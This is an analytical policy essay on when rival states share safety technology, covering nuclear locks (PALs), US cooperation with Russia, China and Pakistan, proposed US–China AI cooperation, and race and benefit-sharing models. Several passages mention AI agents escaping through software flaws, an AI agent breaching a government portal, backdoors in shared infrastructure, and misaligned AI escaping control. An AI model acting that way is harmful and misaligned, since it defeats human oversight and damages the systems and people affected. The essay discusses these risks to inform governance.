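A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon to prevent anyone from arming it without the code. A Columbia University page on PALs says they guard against people including terrorists with a stolen bomb, insane American officers, and allies acting on their own. The first PALs were simple combination locks, and later ones disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes.

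In 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where allied crews handled some of them and advancing Soviet forces might have captured others. The armed forces had resisted the locks because they feared losing their independence and worried that a lock might fail in a war. PALs made each weapon safer, but they also encouraged the government to spread warheads more widely across Europe and into more exposed places, because it could do so without losing control of them.

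In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links (PALs), which lock nuclear weapons against unauthorized use. John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, also described the locks in a public speech in December 1962. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, say the sharing happened because both countries saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation and because early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information.

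This case passes the test easily. L was enormous because a Soviet officer who fired without orders could have started a nuclear war, and S was small because a lock doesn't increase a missile's range. Δp is harder to judge, since the Soviet Union had its own strict controls over warheads and it is unclear how much the American disclosure added to them.

### France, Russia, China and Pakistan

France was an ally, but American law restricted what officials could tell it about warheads. In the early 1970s the Nixon administration got around this with "negative guidance", in which French specialists described their plans and Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. Richard Ullman revealed the practice in *Foreign Policy* in 1989. The help covered weapon design and missiles as well as safety, so it made France more capable, which the United States could accept far more easily in an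 ally than in the Soviet Union.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia struggled to pay for guarding its warheads and nuclear material. A thief might have sold a weapon to terrorists who would use it on an American city. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar sponsored a law to help, which led to the programme known as Cooperative Threat Reduction. It paid for armoured blankets and safer railway wagons to protect warheads in transit, better storage, and the dismantling of missiles and bombers. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the warheads they had inherited to Russia.

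American and Russian weapons laboratories also worked together on guarding and counting nuclear material. The Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* calls the two countries' work successful and credits both cooperative and independent efforts with improving security. Critics in Congress objected that American funding let Russia spend more of its own money on new weapons. Most of the cooperation ended after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

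The United States gave China less help. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the United States led in nuclear science, safety and security, while China came late to them and was eager to learn. The two countries' weapons laboratories began exchanges on protecting nuclear material in the 1990s, but the United States did not share PALs, and accusations of Chinese espionage stopped the exchanges at the end of the decade.

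Some cooperation later resumed, and in 2016 the two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American non-profit, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. Chinese and American experts still met at the centre in July 2026.

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States worried that terrorists might get hold of a Pakistani nuclear weapon. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had secretly spent almost $100 million to help Pakistan guard its arsenal. The aid included helicopters, night-vision goggles, detection equipment and training. The administration considered sharing permissive action links (PALs) but decided against it.

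One obstacle was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids the recognised nuclear powers from helping other countries make nuclear weapons. Pakistan has nuclear weapons, but the treaty does not recognise it as a nuclear power. The Americans also did not want to reveal how their warheads worked, and the Pakistanis feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

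### Ding's explanation

In *Keep your enemies safer*, Jeffrey Ding (2024) uses the Soviet, Russian, Chinese and Pakistani cases to explain when the United States shared nuclear safety technology. He argues that sharing depended largely on how complex the technology was. An official can describe a simple lock in a speech, so political will is enough to share it. By the 1990s, safety technology was much more closely tied to warhead design, so helping another country use it required detailed discussion of both countries' weapons, along with practical skills that engineers learn by working together. That was possible only if the two countries' scientists had learned to trust each other.

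American and Russian scientists had built such trust. In 1988, for example, they measured each other's nuclear explosions in a joint experiment on how to verify limits on testing. American ties with Chinese scientists were newer, and those with Pakistani scientists were weaker still.

The explanation fits these cases, but there are only four of them, and the United States is the leading country in each. Friendlier politics might also explain why Russia received more help than China in the 1990s. Even so, complexity helps explain why the United States could help the Soviet Union at the height of the Cold War but held back from Pakistan, officially its partner.

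### Four areas of AI safety

Bucknall and colleagues apply a similar analysis to technical work on AI safety. They identify four ways that cooperation could harm a country:

- It could advance the most capable AI everywhere.
- It could help the rival more than the country itself.
- It could expose secrets about other sensitive technology.
- It could give the rival an opportunity for sabotage or misuse.

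The table summarises how they apply these risks to four kinds of work.

| Area | Risk of raising capability | Risk to secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems, chips or data centres | Mostly low | Inspectors might learn about hardware and security | A rival could hide a flaw that lets it cheat |
| Protocols: agreed procedures and standards | Low if they record what everyone knows | Avoidable | A rival could bend standards to its own interests |
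| Infrastructure: shared computing and software | Moderate, because it has many uses | Depends on what it builds on | A rival could misuse computing or insert a backdoor |
| Evaluations: tests of what models can and will do | Low, except for methods that draw out the best performance | High for cyber and weapons tests | Joint tests could expose models and systems |

Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not rule out the latter two. They assess the risks of cooperation but do not measure its benefits, so their ranking indicates where S is likely to be small but not where Δp × L is largest. For example, a protocol that only describes what both countries already do may be easy to share because it changes very little.

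A method for verifying how much computing a country has used could lower risk by helping rivals trust an agreement to slow AI development, even though it wouldn't make either country's AI any safer. The Open Skies Treaty offers a model for limiting what such checks reveal. It let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An AI inspector could similarly measure computing without seeing the model itself. A rival might still plant a flaw in a jointly built verification tool, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing it in the open and paying people who find flaws.

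Incident reports are almost as simple to share as the early PALs. If one country learns that its AI agents escape through a common software flaw, it can warn the other in a few sentences. Both could then fix the flaw, although either could also use the information to attack systems that still had it. Companies also have commercial reasons not to report failures. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that reporting a failure hurts whoever reports it and benefits everyone else. They add that the United States can cooperate on containing such incidents without trusting China, sharing frontier models or slowing its AI development.

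Some tests are also safe to share. A test of whether a model gives false or biased answers reveals little of military value. But a realistic test of whether a model can attack a power grid could reveal weaknesses in the grid, and a good test of weapons knowledge could help a developer measure its progress towards a weapon.

### When safety research makes AI more useful

The hardest methods to share are those that make AI both safer and more useful. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The method can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes it better at following ordinary instructions. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to use it, and a rival that received it would gain capability along with safety.

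Sharing testing methods can create the same problem. To find out how much harm a model could do, evaluators look for ways to draw out its best performance. Bucknall and colleagues note that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. An evaluator who shares such a technique with a rival also shows the rival how to get more from its own models.

If L is 100, a new training method that lowered the rival's accident risk by three percentage points would be worth 3 to the sharer. But if the method also improved the rival's AI enough that the sharer lost 5 in relative strength, the sharer would keep it secret. A monitoring tool that lowered the risk by only two points, at a strategic loss of 0.5, would be worth sharing. A government that applies this test will therefore tend to share minor safety tools and withhold the most valuable ones.

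The American government's 2025 action plan treats control over AI as a source of military strength. A reliable Chinese military AI might be less likely to cause an accident, but it would also be a more effective weapon, so American officials are unlikely to help China build one.

Bucknall and colleagues see less risk in cooperating to evaluate systems that monitor and control AI from outside than in cooperating to evaluate the models themselves. Such monitoring and control systems are the nearest AI equivalent to a PAL. Standards for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, have a similar purpose because they keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the model. But if better security also kept American spies out of Chinese laboratories, the United States would have to count the lost intelligence as part of S.

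Much safety research is already public. From 2017 on, American researchers wrote more AI safety papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other country, although most of their papers had no foreign co-author. Rivals can use published methods without a diplomatic agreement, so official cooperation matters more for securing inspection rights and for sharing incident details and other information that a government or company would otherwise keep secret. Researchers who share unpublished work may also have to check sanctions lists and export controls, which were not written with AI safety in mind.

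### Would a safer rival go faster?

A rival that feels safer may take more risks. In the basic model, risk equals kx², and a country that chooses its speed freely goes twice as fast if k halves. Suppose the host in the earlier example, which chose a speed of 0.4 and a risk of 4%, receives technology that halves k from 0.25 to 0.125. It now chooses a speed of 0.8, and the risk rises to 8%. The host's net gain and the rest of the world's net loss both double from 1 to 2.

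In this model, sharing safety technology defeats its own purpose if the recipient speeds up enough in response. If the technology halves k, the risk falls as long as speed rises by less than about 41%. A country short of advanced chips might not be able to speed up that much. A country already racing as fast as it can cannot speed up at all, so better safety technology lowers its risk. The danger is greatest with a rival that is holding back because it fears an accident.

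The recipient could also cut its own safety work and use the computing it saves for capability research. But in Gan's scenario, racing laboratories spend only 5% of their computing on safety, so they could free little. A larger worry is that safer systems would encourage a government to use AI in more dangerous settings, as coded locks (PALs) encouraged the United States to spread its nuclear warheads more widely.

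A country can reduce this problem by sharing technology that helps only after something has gone wrong. A warning about an escaped agent helps a rival contain it but does little to make the rival's next model safe enough to release early. The country could also offer more valuable technology in return for a limit on speed, but it would then need a way to verify the limit.

### The American–Chinese dialogue of 2026

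American and Chinese officials held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump visited China in May 2026, Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal AI dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first such dialogue under Trump.

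*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials saw an advantage beyond safety, because talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. If so, talks could help the United States strategically rather than hurt it. But China could learn about the United States in the same way, so the advantage would go to whichever side learned more.

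In late September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council said "in November 2026", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Bucknall and colleagues had recommended settling these questions with a common definition of an AI incident and rules on what to report to whom. A 1971 nuclear agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was more specific. It required each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental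 or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries also expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging general procedures would fall into one of the easier areas that Bucknall and colleagues identify, while exchanging the tests themselves, especially those for cyberattacks or weapons, would fall into one of the harder ones.

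Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a less specific account, reporting that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

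Neither government has explained how the understanding on military AI would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments would also have to decide which actions count as major and how much a human must do. For example, an officer with ten seconds to approve 500 targets is involved in the decision but can hardly assess the targets.

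| Measure | What the governments announced | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | A further exchange in or by November | The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November |
| AI incident channel | An agreement in September to set it up | Bessent still described it as agreed, not as in use |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's expectation, stated on 10 November | A plan |
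| Human involvement in military decisions | An understanding between the leaders, by Bessent's account | No public explanation of how it would work |
| Military crisis communications | An agreement in September to speed up work on a memorandum | A working group met on 2 and 3 November |

The last measure covers military crises in general. It has gone furthest in practice, but its history shows that such arrangements are fragile. China suspended an earlier hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China and the United States agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. An AI incident channel could fail in the same way, just when the two governments most needed it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) therefore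 urges them to make a habit of talking before a crisis begins.

So far, the results are what Bucknall and colleagues call coordination, in which countries state shared goals and pursue them separately. They reserve "collaboration" for joint work, such as the tests that American and British institutes ran on an OpenAI model. The United States and China have not announced any such joint tests.

The US and China have remained rivals during the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Restricting chips during the talks is consistent with the test for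 sharing, since a country can warn its rival about accidents while withholding hardware that would make the rival stronger.

The incident channel would connect only the two host countries. If an American AI agent breached another Australian government portal, Australia would still depend on OpenAI or the US government to report the breach.

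## Sharing the gains as a way to narrow the gap

Sharing the economic gains from AI can reduce what a country gains by going faster. Sharing safety technology doesn't do this, although it can make a rival's AI less dangerous. In the basic model, the host's captured share (a = 0.5) is twice its harm share (h = 0.25). If the host had to pass half of its gain to people abroad, a would fall to 0.25, equal to h, and the host would choose the globally optimal speed.

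### Why a share differs from a gift

A fixed gift would not slow the host, because the host would still gain as much from each extra unit of speed. Sharing slows the host only if the amount shared rises with the host's gain and the host commits to sharing before it chooses its speed.

The host must pass on a fraction equal to 1 − h/a, so the percentage depends on the danger. With the central estimate of 0.4 for a, it is about 23% in the payments attack described earlier, where h is 31%, and 80% in the pandemic that the host holds back, where h is 8%.

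The moral case for sharing would hold even if AI were perfectly safe. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing to it. One of its arguments, based on human rights, loses its force once people's basic needs are met, whereas the share needed to restrain a host depends on the danger. The recipients might differ too, since the human rights argument favours the poorest people, while a government trying to end a race would start with its closest rival.

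### Splitting the prize between rivals

If the winner shares its gains with its rival, each side has less to lose by coming second and so less reason to hurry. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, rivals deploy once the prize exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), where S is the follower's share, I is the cost of deployment and π is the chance that the system is safe. This threshold rises with S, so rivals wait for a larger prize when the follower gets a larger share.

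Let K be each country's expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D. A planner who counted both countries' losses would wait until the prize reached (I + 2K)/π. The rivals wait equally long if:

S = K/(I + 2K)

This is the paper's formula in shorter notation. With I = 1 and K = 40, as in the earlier example, the follower must receive 40/81, or about 49.4%. Doubling the possible loss raises the share to 49.7%, and the share approaches one half as the loss grows.

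At this share, the leader keeps 41/81 of the prize and bears 41/81 of the total expected cost, which consists of its own loss of 40, its rival's loss of 40 and the deployment cost of 1. This is therefore another form of the rule that a should equal h, and it removes both the race and the externality.

Smaller shares achieve surprisingly little:

| Follower's share of the prize | Prize at which rivals deploy |
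|---|---|
| 0% | 1.7 |
| 25% | 3.3 |
| 40% | 8.3 |
| 45% | 16.7 |
| 49% | 83 |
| 49.4% | 135 |

Even if the follower receives 40% of the prize, the leader's share is still larger by a fifth of the prize, and deployment costs only 1. If the follower receives exactly half, no prize is large enough to make leading worthwhile, because the leader alone pays for deployment. The paper accepts some excess delay as a buffer, since people can recover from a late start but not from extinction.

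### Making the leader liable

The alternative is to charge the leader a penalty if its system proves unsafe. When the winner takes everything, a penalty P raises the threshold to (I + (1 − π)P)/π, which matches the planner's threshold when P is 2D, or 200 in the example. Without a rival, a penalty of D would be enough, because the leader would already account for its own loss. In the race, that loss cancels out of the leader's decision, so the penalty has to equal both countries' losses.

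Partial liability works better than partial sharing in this example. A penalty of 20, a tenth of the full amount, raises the threshold from 1.7 to 15. Adding a 40% share for the follower raises it to 75, because the two measures multiply each other's effect.

No government or company could put up twice the cost of global ruin, and nobody could collect it after extinction. The paper therefore proposes that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster follows. Because that loss would be certain, a deposit of 80 would deter uncertified deployment as much as a penalty of 200 that applied only if the system proved unsafe.

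Both amounts remain unrealistic for an existential disaster, and according to the paper, liability works best for disasters that people survive. A sovereign state could also certify its own system or seize a deposit held on its territory. It might willingly forfeit the money if it expected to gain dominance.

### The windfall clause

Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies promise to donate much of any extremely large future profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. The losing firm receives nothing directly, but the gap between winning and losing shrinks because the winner keeps less.

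The effect depends on how firms feel about the chosen causes. Let d be 0 if a firm values a donation as much as keeping the money, and 1 if it considers the donation as bad as a disaster. If the winner donates a fraction τ of the prize, the clause multiplies enmity between firms by:

(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

One of Bova and colleagues' examples has two firms, enmity of 0.5, a capability range of 2 and public knowledge of capabilities. Their formulas give a 23% chance of disaster without a clause. If d is 0.2, pledging half the prize lowers the chance to about 13%, and pledging all of it removes the danger. Partial pledges help more here than in the preemption model because safety improves gradually as enmity falls.

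Firms can gain from joining because they may value a safe prize that goes to a good cause more than a chance at a dangerous one. In this example, the full pledge raises each firm's expected payoff from 0.58 to 0.8 and is worthwhile as long as d is below about 0.42. The clause takes effect only once all firms have joined, to stop them from waiting for others to sign first.

Bova and colleagues also ask whether a firm would still want a clause after learning it is ahead. Suppose the leader would otherwise deploy a system with a 60% chance of working. With d at 0.2, pledging about 45% of the prize would make full safety its best choice and raise its payoff from 0.6 to 0.91. But a leader far enough ahead to be fully safe anyway gains nothing by joining.

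The model covers firms and assumes that the winner can divide the prize. Bova and colleagues leave to future research a clause that works across borders and with competitors other than firms. Where the money goes also matters. If American companies gave their windfalls to American causes, the race between them would ease, but the host country would still capture the same share of the gains.

### Access for non-host states

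Markets already spread some of AI's benefits abroad. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes this passive spread from deliberate mechanisms such as the windfall clause. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three deliberate approaches: sharing resources such as computing power and data, giving access to AI systems, and transferring part of the financial proceeds. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) warns that billions of people could miss out on AI's benefits and that systematic mechanisms to prevent this are lacking.

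Access and money affect the host's speed differently, because sharing slows the host only if it reduces what the host itself gains from speed. Suppose wider access raised the world's gain per unit of speed from 10 to 12, and the whole increase went to people abroad. The host's captured share would fall from 0.5 to about 0.42, but its own gain would be the same, so it would still choose a speed of 0.4 and the risk of catastrophe would stay at 4%. The gap would narrow only because the global optimum would rise from 0.2 to 0.24. The world's net gain would improve from 0 to 0.8.

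Several proposals offer countries access to AI technology in return for restraint. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a Frontier AI Collaborative that could offer membership and safe technology to countries that accept stricter regulation or limit military AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty organisation for advanced AI whose rules would include benefit-sharing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) presents sharing resources and technology as a way to persuade states behind the frontier to join a safety agreement.

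Restraint by those states could prevent new competitors from emerging, but it would not slow the existing leaders unless they also accepted limits. The host would also have to give up some control to guarantee access, because if it only made a promise, it could still withdraw access as suddenly as the American government did in June 2026.

### Paying the host to slow down

Non-host states could also pay the host to slow down. In the worked example, if the host slows from 0.4 to 0.2, it loses 0.25 and everyone else gains 1.25. Any payment between those amounts would leave both sides better off.

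The payment would be hard to collect. A state with a thousandth of the gain and a hundredth of the harm benefits by 0.028, so at least nine such states would have to contribute to reach the minimum, and each would prefer to let the others pay. An agreement could be written to take effect only once enough states had signed, as with the windfall clause.

The payers would also need to check that the host slowed down, unless they bought a share of its gains instead. Suppose they paid 0.75 in advance for half of whatever the host gained from AI. At a speed of 0.2 they would get 0.5 back, so the net cost would still be 0.25. The host would now choose 0.2 in its own interest, but the payers would need honest accounts of the gains and confidence that the host would hand over their half.

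Payments might encourage a host to threaten a faster pace to raise the price. They would also be hard to defend morally if poor states had to pay a rich one to stop endangering them.

### Publishing every capability finding

Developers could share knowledge instead of money. In Gan's model, the race disappears if every laboratory immediately publishes all its findings about making AI more capable. They all then work from one shared frontier, so none can get ahead. The hazard externality between laboratories also disappears, because each laboratory's research changes the shared danger and everyone's arrival date in the same proportion.

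Publication would therefore slow the laboratories to the pace a common rule would set. In Gan's main scenario, this slowdown cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 6%. However, the model includes only the laboratories' own stakes, so even the coordinated pace doesn't account for harm to the public.

Delays and secrecy would bring back part of the race. In Gan's calibration, each month of head start improves a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 8%, and six months improves them by 57%.

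The risk of misuse is a more serious objection. Gan's model covers only catastrophes in which misaligned AI fails or escapes control, so it leaves out the danger that published findings would help terrorists. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing can widen access to dangerous capabilities. In Gan's less dangerous scenario, publication would cut the risk of catastrophe from 25% to about 4%. It would do more harm than good if it also created an independent chance of more than about 22% that misuse would cause an equally bad disaster.

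Foreign rivals pose another problem, which Gan acknowledges but does not model. If American laboratories published everything and Chinese ones kept their best findings secret, China could combine both sets of discoveries and take the lead. Sharing findings only among domestic laboratories would require keeping them from foreigners, and the race between countries would continue. China's open-weight releases would not solve this, because a released model does not reveal all the research behind it or what the developer is working on next.

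### Whether a winner would keep its promise

The winner could decide not to share. Bova and colleagues note that a company with a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it, and a state with a decisive military lead would have even less to fear.

In the preemption model, even small doubts about whether the leader will pay its rival can sharply lower the threshold for deployment. If the leader promised 49.4% of the prize but had only a 90% chance of paying, the rival's expected share would be 44.4%, and the threshold would fall from 135 to 15. Promising about 55% would restore the original threshold, but if the chance of payment were below 49%, even promising the entire prize would not be enough.

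Sharing gains before anyone wins is more credible than promising to share them afterward. Rivals could hold stakes in each other's developers or receive payments in stages as AI improves. These arrangements would still depend on governments respecting foreign property when they are strongly tempted to seize it. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* predicts that governance structures will come under great strain as AI approaches an intelligence explosion, a period in which it improves itself very rapidly.

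### What a host would have to give up

In the worked example, a host that shared half of its gain without compensation would reduce its own net gain from 1 to 0.25. It therefore has good reason to prefer a high captured share, even though the rest of the world would benefit by 1.75 from sharing. Two evenly matched rivals are more likely to agree to share, since neither knows which of them will end up giving up gains.

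Host governments may favour the kinds of sharing that require them to give up the least. Dennis and colleagues report that officials in the Trump administration have promoted foreign access to American AI as a way to counter adversaries' influence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that sharing may appeal to leading states that want more of the world market. Such exports can help users abroad, but if they also raise American profits, they give the United States more reason to develop AI quickly. A host could also use other countries' dependence on its AI to pressure them.

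Military advantage is a positional good, so it is harder to share than profit. In the example where speed also brings a strategic gain of 2x, the host would have to give away 90% of its economic gain to reach the global optimum. Above 2.5x, even giving away all of it would not be enough. The host would then slow to the global optimum only if its lead became less valuable, for instance through verified limits on military uses of AI.
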